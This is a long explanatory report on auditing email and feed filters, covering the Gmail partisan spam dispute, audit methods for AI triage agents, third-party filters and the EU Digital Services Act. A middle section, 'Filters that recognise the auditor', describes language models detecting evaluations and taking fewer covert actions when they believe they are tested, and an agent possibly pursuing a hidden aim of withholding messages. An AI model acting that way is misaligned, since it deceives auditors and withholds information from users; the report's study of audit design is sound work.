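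Wording therefore doesn't explain most of the disparity. But the pairs could still differ in the sender's reputation, which depends partly on how often recipients complained about earlier mail. The researchers checked which companies' servers had sent the emails and found that four large marketing firms handled over 80% of each party's mail. They thought a filter was unlikely to penalise such firms. Two campaigns can share a firm's servers and still have different reputations, though, because Google also considers the domain and users' reactions.

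Volume may have mattered too. In weeks when a party sent more email, Gmail tended to put a larger share of it in spam. The correlation was moderate, at 0.45 for Democrats and 0.44 for Republicans.

The researchers suggest that users' spam reports could also have produced the bias without any intent by the services. If enough recipients marked certain campaign emails as spam, the filter could have learned to treat similar emails as spam for everyone. The researchers concluded that they had "no reason to believe" the services had deliberately created the bias.

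### The complaint to the Federal Election Commission

Republican committees nevertheless used the study to accuse Google of helping Democrats. In April 2022 they complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, that Gmail's filtering amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats.

Google replied that the study covered only 34 Gmail addresses when Gmail had 1.5 billion users, and only four addresses for each kind of interaction. It also said the study ignored whether senders authenticated their mail and how other users flagged it, according to the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023).

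The missing information about senders is a much more serious problem than the small number of accounts, because it could explain the whole gap. All 22 untouched Gmail accounts gave similar results, so another thousand like them would probably have done the same.

The commissioners rejected the complaint 6–0, as the FEC's *MUR #7991* case record shows. They based their decision on the filter's purpose and accepted Google's account that it was commercial, so they didn't have to decide whether the study was right. Even if the filter did affect the parties differently, they wrote, "the fact that a service or action benefits a candidate is not dispositive", as quoted in MediaPost's *FEC Throws Out Republicans' Complaint Over Gmail Spam Filter*.

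### The Republican National Committee's lawsuit

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*). The RNC alleged that Gmail had diverted RNC emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September.

A judge dismissed the suit in 2023. He called it a "close case" but found that the RNC had not adequately alleged bad faith, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The RNC then added an allegation that the diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email than before, according to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026).

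That timing could mean that the company stopped suppressing emails when it got caught, that its engineers found a fault after the lawsuit drew their attention to it, or that the RNC changed how it sent its mail. A dated record of changes to the filter could help distinguish these explanations. The judge dismissed the case again, this time with prejudice, so the RNC could appeal but not refile it, according to TechRadar's *Republican National Committee loses legal claim that Gmail marked fundraising emails*.

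The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal on 16 January 2026 without deciding whether the filter was biased (*Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, 2026). The judges relied heavily on the RNC being a sender and not a Gmail user. It had no "special relationship" with Google under California law and no standing to sue for discrimination. It couldn't get an injunction either, because by its own account the problem had stopped in 2022. The judges also worried that a duty of care towards senders would discourage useful spam filtering.

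The ruling isn't a precedent and covers only certain claims under California law. Still, it shows a problem that would also affect triage agents. The tenants' association may know that its emails get no response but have no legal relationship with the agent's operator, while the tenant, who does have that relationship, doesn't know about the emails.

### WinRed and the blocklist

The dispute resumed in August 2025, when the *New York Post* reported on a memo from Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. In the memo, the firm complained that Gmail was flagging emails that linked to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, but not those that linked to ActBlue, the Democratic one.

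On 28 August Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned Google's chief executive in a letter that partisan filtering might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices (FTC, 2025). The letter relied mainly on the press report and on complaints to the agency, and didn't cite the 2020 test accounts. The FTC announced no investigation at the time. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the filters use objective signals, such as how often people mark a sender's emails as spam, and apply them equally to all senders.

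Krebs on Security (2025), a site that covers online crime, asked companies that monitor spam using spamtraps, which are email addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything. A sender who reaches one has probably bought or scraped a list. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company, found that WinRed's emails hit its traps far more often than ActBlue's, with a nearly fourfold increase in the last week of July. The head of SURBL, which runs a blocklist of suspicious domains, described the same pattern and attributed it to the fundraisers' mailing lists.

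This explanation is plausible, although SURBL was defending its own listing. It describes WinRed's behaviour in 2025, so it can't explain what Gmail did in 2020. It also doesn't show that every Republican campaign behaved badly. A blocklist that contains WinRed's domain can affect a careful campaign that links to WinRed as much as a careless one, and that filtering would be systematic even if nobody had considered politics.

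*The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, an emailexpert article sympathetic to SURBL, reports that SURBL removed WinRed from its list on 20 August, before Ferguson wrote his letter. According to Le Mahieu's *Google Promises Change After ‘Abuse List’ Labeled GOP Emails ‘Dangerous’*, Google then promised the FTC that it would end the practice behind the warnings, and it stopped using SURBL's data in September.

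A later study by researchers at the Universities of Iowa and Alabama estimates that the filtering cost Republicans $117 million in donations during two periods of 2025. It found that delivery to inboxes returned to normal after Google stopped using the SURBL blocklist, according to *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in The Blaze. Google disputes the study's method. If the finding holds, it suggests that the blocklist caused the filtering. The 2020 study didn't identify a cause for the gap it measured. The Blaze concedes that the research doesn't establish political bias as the cause.

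Republicans continued to report a gap. In March 2026 Townhall, another conservative outlet, covered a report by Inbox.GOP on more than 12,000 emails over 90 days. In that sample, 64% of Democratic emails and 46% of Republican ones reached the inbox. If those 90 days came after Google dropped SURBL, the blocklist can't explain the whole gap. But these raw percentages have the same weakness as the 2020 figures, because they don't separate the effect of a sender's party from that of its reputation.

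In August 2026 Google announced a Verified Sender Program for political committees, four years after running a pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a Democratic strategist who called it a "VIP lane for campaigns" and expected a flood of unwanted email. Cocito (2026), who writes for a company that sells software to Democratic campaigns, disagrees in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, saying that it neither bypasses the spam filter nor guarantees a place in the inbox. The program took effect on 8 September, so anyone comparing campaign emails from before and after that date will have to allow for it.

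### Evidence that could settle intent

Test accounts showed that Gmail treated the parties very differently in 2020, but after six years of argument, nobody outside Google has established why. A hostile engineer, users' complaints or badly maintained mailing lists could each have produced the same disparity. Other evidence could narrow down the possible causes.

| Evidence | Would suggest intent | Would suggest another cause |
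|---|---|---|
| Internal rules and messages | Someone asked for a result that would hurt one party | The rules concern complaints, authentication and volume |
| Change history | Someone altered the filter just before the gap appeared and recorded no technical reason | The gap followed automatic retraining or a blocklist update |
| Tests with matched senders | The gap remains when the senders have equal reputations | The gap disappears when the senders have equal reputations |

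Auditors can run a matched-sender test without Google's cooperation. They could register 20 new domains, authenticate them the same way and send the same volume from each to recipients who have agreed to take part. Ten domains would send Democratic emails and ten would send Republican ones. After a month, each group would switch to the other party's emails. If the spam rates switched too, the content would be the cause. If each group kept its earlier rate, the domains' reputation would be the more likely cause.

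Even a clear result wouldn't prove intent, because a filter can learn from its users to reject one party's language. Only internal rules, messages and change histories could show what anyone intended, and outsiders rarely get them without a regulator or a court order. The RNC's case ended before it reached that stage.

For a triage agent, the rules would include the operator's written instructions to the model, and the change history would need to cover model updates as well as the user's settings. These records could expose an operator who told the agent to hide a competitor's offers. But if the model had developed that aim itself, the records could show no sign of it, because nobody would have written it down.

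### Filters that recognise the auditor

A filter could detect test accounts and behave better for them than for real users. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that similarly detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The car ran cleanly in the test and polluted far more on the road.

The accounts in the 2020 study would have been easy to spot. They were new, had no personal mail and subscribed to 236 campaigns from both parties. Some of them moved every message from one folder to another every five days. There is no evidence that any service recognised them, and Gmail is unlikely to have produced such an embarrassing result on purpose. A service that treated test accounts differently to evade an audit would make its filter look better than it is. This could make a clean result useless as evidence, though it can't easily explain a bad one.

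Conventional software can detect a test only if its operator programs it to, but a language model may notice one unaided. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is roughly the probability of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Newer models may well do better.

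Some models act differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when they believed they were being tested. The researchers didn't test a triage agent in a real inbox, but an agent that deliberately discarded a message would also be withholding information.

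Researchers have also studied audits of a service whose operator knows which questions the auditor asked. The operator could preserve the service's good answers to those questions and change its behavior on everything else. A manipulation-resistant audit has to give an accurate estimate for every model that could have produced the recorded answers. Godinot, Trédan and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions can beat random sampling. Large language models are very flexible, so an auditor shouldn't expect a few carefully chosen test emails to work better than random ones.

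Donated exports can offer better protection against an agent that behaves differently when audited, because the agent has already made the decisions they record. The same is true of a properly drawn random sample. A mailbox export that goes back a year includes months when the donor didn't know about any audit and the agent had no information about one.

Auditors can also use each method to check the other. Suppose an agent shows 95% of appointment changes in test accounts but only 70% in donated mailboxes. The donors' longer histories might explain the difference. To test this, the auditor could copy a consenting donor's history into a test account and see whether the rate falls to 70%. If it stays at 95%, the agent may be recognising the test accounts by something other than their history. Planting messages in real mailboxes would also help, because the agent would see them among an ordinary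 user's mail.

### Repeating the same test for months

Auditors have to repeat a test to learn when a filter changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks AI models biweekly to repeat the same set of passages and records any refusals. The researchers collected 3,121 passages from Wikipedia and translated them into Chinese. The passages cover 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, plus 20 that are heavily censored in China.

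The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the material. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had announced. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, often refused topics that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not.

The system also detected changes that no company had announced. GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse material about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail the drugs. The researchers treat these coincidences as leads to investigate. A few refusals can also change the results a lot, because the 52 categories average only about 60 passages each.

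The same approach could work for a triage agent. An auditor could give it the same 200 news stories every two weeks, ask for a digest of 20, and record which stories it chose. Several runs each time would show how much the choice varies by chance. If stories critical of the operator appeared in most digests until June and in none afterwards, the auditor would know roughly when the change happened and could look for its cause.

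Omissions are harder to detect than refusals, because a refusal is usually visible to the user. When an agent leaves out a story, the digest still looks normal, so the auditor has to compare it with the full list. A fixed set of stories also becomes easier to recognise the longer it stays in use. The auditor could keep some stories secret and replace a few each time, but this would make comparisons with earlier months less exact.

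### Researchers' access under Article 40

All these methods observe a filter from outside. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal way to obtain data held by the company that runs the filter. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, meaning designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

To get data that isn't public, a researcher goes through these steps:

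1. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the law.
2. The application has to show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge.
3. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights, or the measures that companies take against them.
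4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request for the data.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

Researchers have been able to use this procedure since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The data they can request under those rules includes records of what individual users saw and the results of companies' own experiments. If a platform compared two rankings in an experiment, the results could show that it knew about a disparity before choosing between them, which would be much stronger evidence of intent than an outside measurement.

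A separate part of Article 40 requires companies to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public on their services. The Commission fined X in 2025 partly for failing to do this.

The procedure could help researchers study Google's AI Overviews in web search. An outsider can see which sources an overview cites but not which pages the system retrieved and left out. A vetted researcher could ask Google for lists of both for a sample of health questions, then count how often the overviews omitted warnings about a medicine. The lists would still not include pages that the search engine never retrieved.

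Because Google still produces the data, researchers should check it against donated records. For example, if 200 volunteers had saved the overviews they saw, researchers could look for those overviews in Google's files.

Article 40 wouldn't have helped with the Gmail dispute, even in Europe. Email services are not online platforms under the DSA, so nobody can use this procedure to ask how a private mailbox was filtered. Repeating the 2020 study with AI Inbox would again require test accounts, or mailboxes donated by people willing to let researchers count their mail.

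## Would letting users choose a third-party filter make filtering easier to check?

If another company's filter could sort the same mail, a tenant who distrusts a triage agent could compare what each one shows and leaves out, without waiting for an outside audit. A third-party filter, also known as middleware, is one the user chooses from someone other than the service that carries the content. Its best-known supporters mainly want to weaken large platforms' control over public debate, so easier checking would be a side benefit.

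### Separating the filter from the service

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Protocols, Not Platforms* for a return to open protocols, which are technical rules that any company's software can use. Anyone could then build an interface or a filter, and users would decide what they were willing to see.

In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama similarly proposed that platforms open their programming interfaces to outside companies, which would offer users a choice of filters (ProMarket, 2020). Fukuyama argued that big corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress (quoted in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*).

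Under the proposal, Google would still receive and store Gmail users' mail, but another company would rank and summarise it. Email is already closer to this than social media is, because open standards such as IMAP let people read the same mailbox in different programs.

### Privacy, money and fragmentation

A filter has to read what it sorts, so every filter a user tries may give another company the chance to leak or misuse the data. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists this risk among the main objections to middleware. The risk matters less for public posts than for private mail. Running the filter on the user's own device would keep the mail from other companies, but the device may only be able to run a smaller model.

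Someone also has to pay for the servers. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds on the social network Bluesky told Zhou and colleagues that about 150 donors used to cover most of its server costs, but no longer do. The creator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated that ads, which make up about 2% of its posts, had earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year. That might be enough for a hobby project, but probably not for a company that runs a language model on every message. An email filter could charge its users instead, as Google did when it first offered AI Inbox only to paying subscribers.

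Fragmentation is a harder problem, since people might choose filters that show them only what they already believe. Several critics argued that middleware wouldn't stem toxic content and might intensify it. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) replied that most of them had overlooked how illegitimate it would be to use public or private power to suppress such content. His reply is about who should decide, so the critics could still be right about the effects. These objections apply to an agent that selects news, but have little force for one that sorts appointment notices.

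### Feeds and labels on Bluesky

Bluesky, which now has over 45 million users, has let anyone create a feed for others since 2023. In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 of these custom feeds. About 49,000 had at least one subscriber, and at least half of those had three or fewer. Only 121 had more than 1,000, and the largest had 50,757. The researchers counted likes as subscriptions because Bluesky doesn't reveal who views a feed, so the real audiences may be larger.

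Most custom feeds select posts by keyword, but some rank them for each user. One of these, MySky, considers both whether a post seems constructive and how people might react to it. It had more than 60,000 users by the end of August, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). Its settings panel shows the whole ranking process as it runs, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. This makes it easier to inspect than most filters, although users still have to judge what counts as "constructive".

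Bluesky also separates labelling from hiding. A labelling service attaches a tag such as "rude" to a post, and users choose whether to hide posts with that tag, see a warning first or see them as normal. Bluesky (2026) reports that its own service applied 16.49 million labels in 2025, about 95% of them automatically. It doesn't report how many labels independent services applied, but Zhou and colleagues interviewed a creator who had built a popular labeller for AI-generated images.

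A triage agent could likewise label a message "newsletter" and let the user decide what happens to newsletters. The label would stay on the message, so the user could list all messages with that label and find the clinic's notice among them.

### Reordering X without its permission

Researchers have also changed a platform's ranking without its cooperation. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted a user's X feed and sent it to their server. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for violence. The server treated a post with at least four signs as hostile, reordered the feed and sent it back. The feed took about three seconds longer to open at first.

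The ten-day experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American users completed it. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down in one group's feeds and added more to another's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds it left unchanged.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each effect with three years or more of change in American attitudes, but the margins of error extend almost to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. They have released their code so others can build their own rankings, according to the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025).

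The extension moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day (the median was 22), but 74% of all participants, including those in the control groups, noticed no effect on their experience of X. A third-party filter can apparently be as hard to notice as the platform's own.

The extension also couldn't access every post X had to choose from. To show people more hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. Gamba and colleagues point out that such tools work only on the list the platform has already assembled. An extension that reorders Gmail's summaries would have the same limit unless it could also read the inbox.

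### Estimating what two filters missed

Suppose a user runs two filters on the same month of mail, then marks which of the messages they showed were important. Filter A showed 40 important messages and filter B showed 35, including 28 that A also showed.

| Important messages | B showed them | B left them out |
|---|---|---|
| A showed them | 28 | 12 |
| A left them out | 7 | Unknown |

The user can immediately read the seven messages that only B showed. To estimate the unknown number, treat B's 35 messages as a test of A. A showed 28 of them, or 80%. If A shows 80% of all important mail, its 40 messages are 80% of the total:

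```
total = 40 ÷ (28 ÷ 35) = 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50
```

A therefore missed about 10 important messages and B about 15. Together they showed 47, so about three appeared in neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch and check how many of them turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 47 to about 54, even if chance is the only source of error.

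Someone who normally uses filter A can check it by looking at the messages that only filter B shows. If each filter shows 600 messages and 400 are the same, that adds 200 messages, or about seven a day. Those 200 include seven of the roughly ten important messages that A missed. Checking five random discards a day would find only about one in 20 of A's wrong discards.

A second filter could also expose a single hidden message. If A's operator hides one letter from a lawyer, random checks will very probably miss it. B showed 70% of the important messages that A showed, so if the letter is no harder for B to recognise than those were, there is about a 70% chance that B will show it to the user.

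Systematic filtering would show up as repeated differences between two filters' results. If filter A shows none of the tenants' association's nine emails and filter B shows seven, the tenant has a good reason to investigate A. But B may rank newsletters higher, so the difference doesn't prove that A is biased.

### When both filters have the same blind spot

The estimate assumes that A's misses are unrelated to B's, which is unlikely if both run on the same model. Suppose that neither filter reads attachments, and that another 20 important messages each consist of a PDF and a one-line note. Both filters miss all 20, so the counts of 40, 35 and 28 don't change and the formula still gives 50.

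| | Estimate | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Important messages | 50 | 70 |
| Missed by A | 10 | 30 |
| Missed by both | 3 | 23 |
| Share that A showed | 80% | 57% |

In the extreme case, two copies of one model show the same 40 messages. The formula then gives 40 × 40 ÷ 40, or 40, which suggests that the filters missed nothing. The estimate can also be too high if A specialises in work mail and B in family mail, because they will have few messages in common even if they miss very little between them.

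Users may not know when two filters share a model. Attie, an app that Bluesky's team announced in March 2026, builds feeds from plain-language requests and runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Bluesky introduces Attie* (2026). A rival's app could run on Claude too. Filters can also share other software. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of Bluesky's custom feeds in 2024, so a fault in SkyFeed could have affected thousands of feeds with different creators.

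Companies that sell filters should therefore disclose which model they use. Even different models will tend to miss the same difficult messages, such as a vague note from a stranger, so the number that both miss is probably higher than the formula's estimate.

Random checks can help test the estimate. In this example, the two filters together show 800 of the 3,600 messages, and both leave out the other 2,800. If only three of those 2,800 are important, checking 150 of them at random has a 15% chance of finding at least one. If 23 are important, the chance is 72%. Finding even one would be a reason to suspect that the filters share a blind spot.

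### Who controls access

Users can compare two filters only if both can access the content. Large social platforms have closed their programming interfaces to the public, which makes outside tools difficult to build, according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025). Bluesky's protocol is open, but a tool developer told Zhou and colleagues that the company's Discover feed could use data on clicks and views that outsiders lacked. Bluesky has since begun to share more of this data.

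Browser extensions can get around closed interfaces, but their developers risk legal trouble. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned an extension that would clear a user's Facebook feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. Facebook had already threatened legal action against the developer of an earlier tool that did this. Zuckerman sued Meta in 2024 to establish that his version would be lawful. A federal judge dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta* that November because Zuckerman hadn't finished the tool, so the ruling didn't settle whether releasing it would be lawful.

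Browser makers can also restrict what extensions do. Chrome extensions could once inspect each request a web page made and decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, which Google announced in 2019 and later enforced in stages, an extension must submit its blocking rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many it can use. Google cited security and speed as reasons for the change. Extension developers disagree about how much blocking power they lost, according to Gamba and colleagues. But Chrome users who want the full version of the ad blocker uBlock Origin now have to switch to a browser such as Firefox.

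AI agents increasingly connect to mailboxes and other services through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Since December 2025 the protocol has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Companies that pay for the top level of membership, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, make up the foundation's governing board, which controls the budget and membership rules. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But user groups have no formal standing, and a person harmed by a decision has no way to challenge it. Gamba and colleagues contrast this arrangement with the Internet Architecture Board, which directs that protocol decisions favour end users when interests conflict.

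The protocol is free to use, and anyone can run their own software for it. However, most agents run on their provider's computers and can connect only to services the provider permits. A provider that sells its own inbox agent could therefore block a rival's filter without changing the protocol.

### Checking the third-party filter

A third-party filter is also a triage agent, and its maker can have a conflict of interest. Adblock Plus was independent of the websites whose ads it blocked. In 2011 its maker, Eyeo, began letting ads through by default if they met its criteria, and it charged larger advertisers for inclusion. German courts upheld the practice, according to Gamba and colleagues. The maker of an email filter could make the same kind of deal with shops. Users could switch to uBlock Origin if they disliked Eyeo's policy, but they first had to know about it.

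Small, well-meaning operators also make mistakes. Bluesky feed creators told Zhou and colleagues that they rarely received feedback. Some didn't fully understand the keyword expressions in their own feeds, so they changed them as little as possible. Publishing the rules doesn't guarantee quick corrections. EasyList, a public list that many ad blockers use, sometimes blocked harmless content for weeks or months before its volunteers fixed the error.

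Both filters therefore need to be checked against an outside record of what arrived, which the mail server can provide. Without one, a user might switch from A to B because B showed seven important messages that A hid, and never learn about 12 later ones that only A would have shown.

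## What does the EU's Digital Services Act require, and does it reach AI triage agents?

The DSA requires the largest online services to offer a version of their ranking that doesn't use a profile of the user. A Dutch court has ordered Meta to make this option easier to find and keep on Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier. An AI inbox almost certainly falls outside these duties.

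### Articles 25, 27 and 38

The duties come from three articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* (Budzinski and Karg, 2022) describes transparency duties as the law's main response to the risk of ideological bias in ranking.

Article 27 applies to online platforms that use a recommender system, an automated system that suggests information to users or decides its order. The platform must state the system's "main parameters" in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. Article 27 doesn't require a platform to offer more than one way of ordering content, but if it offers several, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from where the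 ranked content appears.

Article 38 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests. A feed in time order would qualify, and so would one that showed everybody the same popular posts. The law doesn't require the non-profiled option to be the default.

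Article 25 bans platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. Examples in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made and making one option more time-consuming than another. The ban excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers.

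None of the three articles requires a platform to list what it didn't show. Suppose a tenant follows the tenants' association on Facebook, and the ranked feed leaves out all nine posts the association makes in a month. Article 27 entitles the tenant to a general explanation of the ranking. Under Article 38 the tenant can switch to another feed and may find the posts there, and Article 25 limits how far Meta can obstruct the switch. But Meta doesn't have to tell the tenant that the posts exist. If it had restricted them for breaking its rules, Article 17 would require it to notify the association, but not the association's followers.

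Platforms only have to name their most significant criteria, which leaves another gap. A platform that demoted posts about one competitor could argue that this criterion was too minor to mention because it affected very few posts, even though it would be the only one that mattered to that competitor.

### The feed that reset itself

Facebook and Instagram already offered a chronological feed in 2025, but it was hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when the user closed the app or moved to another section.

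In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to Ireland's regulator, according to *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025). Bits of Freedom also asked Meta to respect users' choice of a chronological feed, but Meta refused and further talks failed. The Netherlands was due to hold a parliamentary election on 29 October, so in September Bits of Freedom took Meta to the District Court of Amsterdam in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent disputes.

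The court ruled against Meta on 2 October. It reasoned that users have to actively select the chronological feed, so moving around the app can't count as deciding to give that feed up. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court found that making people choose again every time they opened the app caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy, contrary to Article 25. It also found breaches of Articles 27 and 38.

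The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for users in the Netherlands:

1. Keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when they move to another section, or close the app or website and reopen it.
2. Make the option directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page in the Android app, and in the Reels video sections of both services.

Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

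Meta argued that any measures should end after the election, because the matter would no longer be urgent, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that together these arguments amounted to a refusal to comply, since the order would have expired long before Meta was ready.

On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, ten weeks after the vote. About 4% of users were due to wait until mid-March because of technical problems.

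Meta had also appealed, but shortly before the January hearing it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law. The appeal ruling of 10 March therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. The judges rejected Meta's claim that the matter was no longer urgent after the election, because users' freedom to gather information was still at stake. They doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because they considered €5 million too weak an incentive for a company with Meta's finances. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days.

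Bits of Freedom lost on some points. It argued that many Instagram users wouldn't realise the small "v" beside "For you" opened a menu with the other feed. The judges thought the symbol was familiar enough. Bits of Freedom had also complained that Meta removed essential functions from the interface when people chose the non-profiled feed, but the judges didn't consider this because the organisation had never asked for an order about it.

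On 21 May Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. Fabbri's account, which covers events up to July 2026, describes the appeal as still pending. Meta has also announced separate proceedings about whether it broke the law, a question that only a court in preliminary proceedings has answered so far.

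The reset would also have made the chronological feed unreliable as a baseline. Someone comparing the two feeds could have selected the chronological one, opened another section and been returned to the profiled feed without noticing. They would then have found little or no difference, however much the ranking had changed.

### Outside the Netherlands

The Dutch orders don't apply in other countries. Bits of Freedom wrote in March 2026 that users elsewhere in the EU were still waiting for the same choice (EDRi, *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, 2026). If Meta wins at the Supreme Court, it could bring back the old design for Dutch users.

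Meta has argued that the Commission and other European regulators should handle the issue, not national courts. Fabbri rejects this as a legal argument, because people can also enforce the DSA in national courts. But he notes that the Commission hasn't published an official interpretation of the rule on switching between feeds. The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 concerned whether the company had properly assessed the risks of addictive design.

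In the United States, Senator John Thune introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019 and again in 2021. It would have required large platforms to offer a version of their ranking that didn't use personal data, except data the user had supplied for that purpose. Congress passed neither bill. In July 2024 the Senate approved similar provisions as part of the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act, but the House never voted on that bill, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

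### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million needed for designation. In October 2025 the figure was 120.4 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

Lawyers disagreed about whether an AI assistant is a search engine, though not about the number of users. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Verfassungsblog article argued that a written answer compiled from websites fits this definition as well as a list of links does. The Commission reached a similar conclusion, calling ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", as quoted in Pinsent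 Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

The term "hybrid" leaves unclear the status of chats that don't involve a web search, such as when someone pastes in a letter and asks for a summary. The lawyers Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network but not its messaging service. They also see a case for treating chat as a "related system" of the search engine. OpenAI would then have to include chat when assessing the risks of its service, even without a separate designation.

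Sources disagree about when OpenAI has to comply. Under Article 33, the duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December 2026. Pinsent Masons gives January 2027, as do Vermeulen and Lemoine. Either date could fit the four-month rule, depending on when the Commission notified OpenAI. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which is probably a mistake because it is only three months after the designation.

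OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to media pluralism, so Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. Such an assessment would come closer to examining omissions than anything in Articles 25, 27 and 38. But OpenAI would carry it out itself, for publishers in general, and wouldn't have to tell users which sources an answer left out.

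Advertising gives OpenAI a possible motive for leaving things out of ChatGPT's answers. It recently began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European countries and says they don't influence the answers, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The DSA will require it to publish a repository of those ads. Researchers could use it to see who had advertised, then test whether ChatGPT mentions the advertisers' competitors less often. The repository wouldn't list the competitors an answer omitted.

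### A social feed, ChatGPT search and an AI inbox

The table applies the three articles to three services. The last row separates what an authority has decided from what follows only from the wording of the law.

| | Facebook's feed | ChatGPT search | An AI inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Very large online platform | Very large online search engine | Part of an email service |
| Article 25, no manipulative design | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
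| Article 27, main criteria and switching | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Article 38, non-profiled option | Applies | Probably applies | Doesn't apply |
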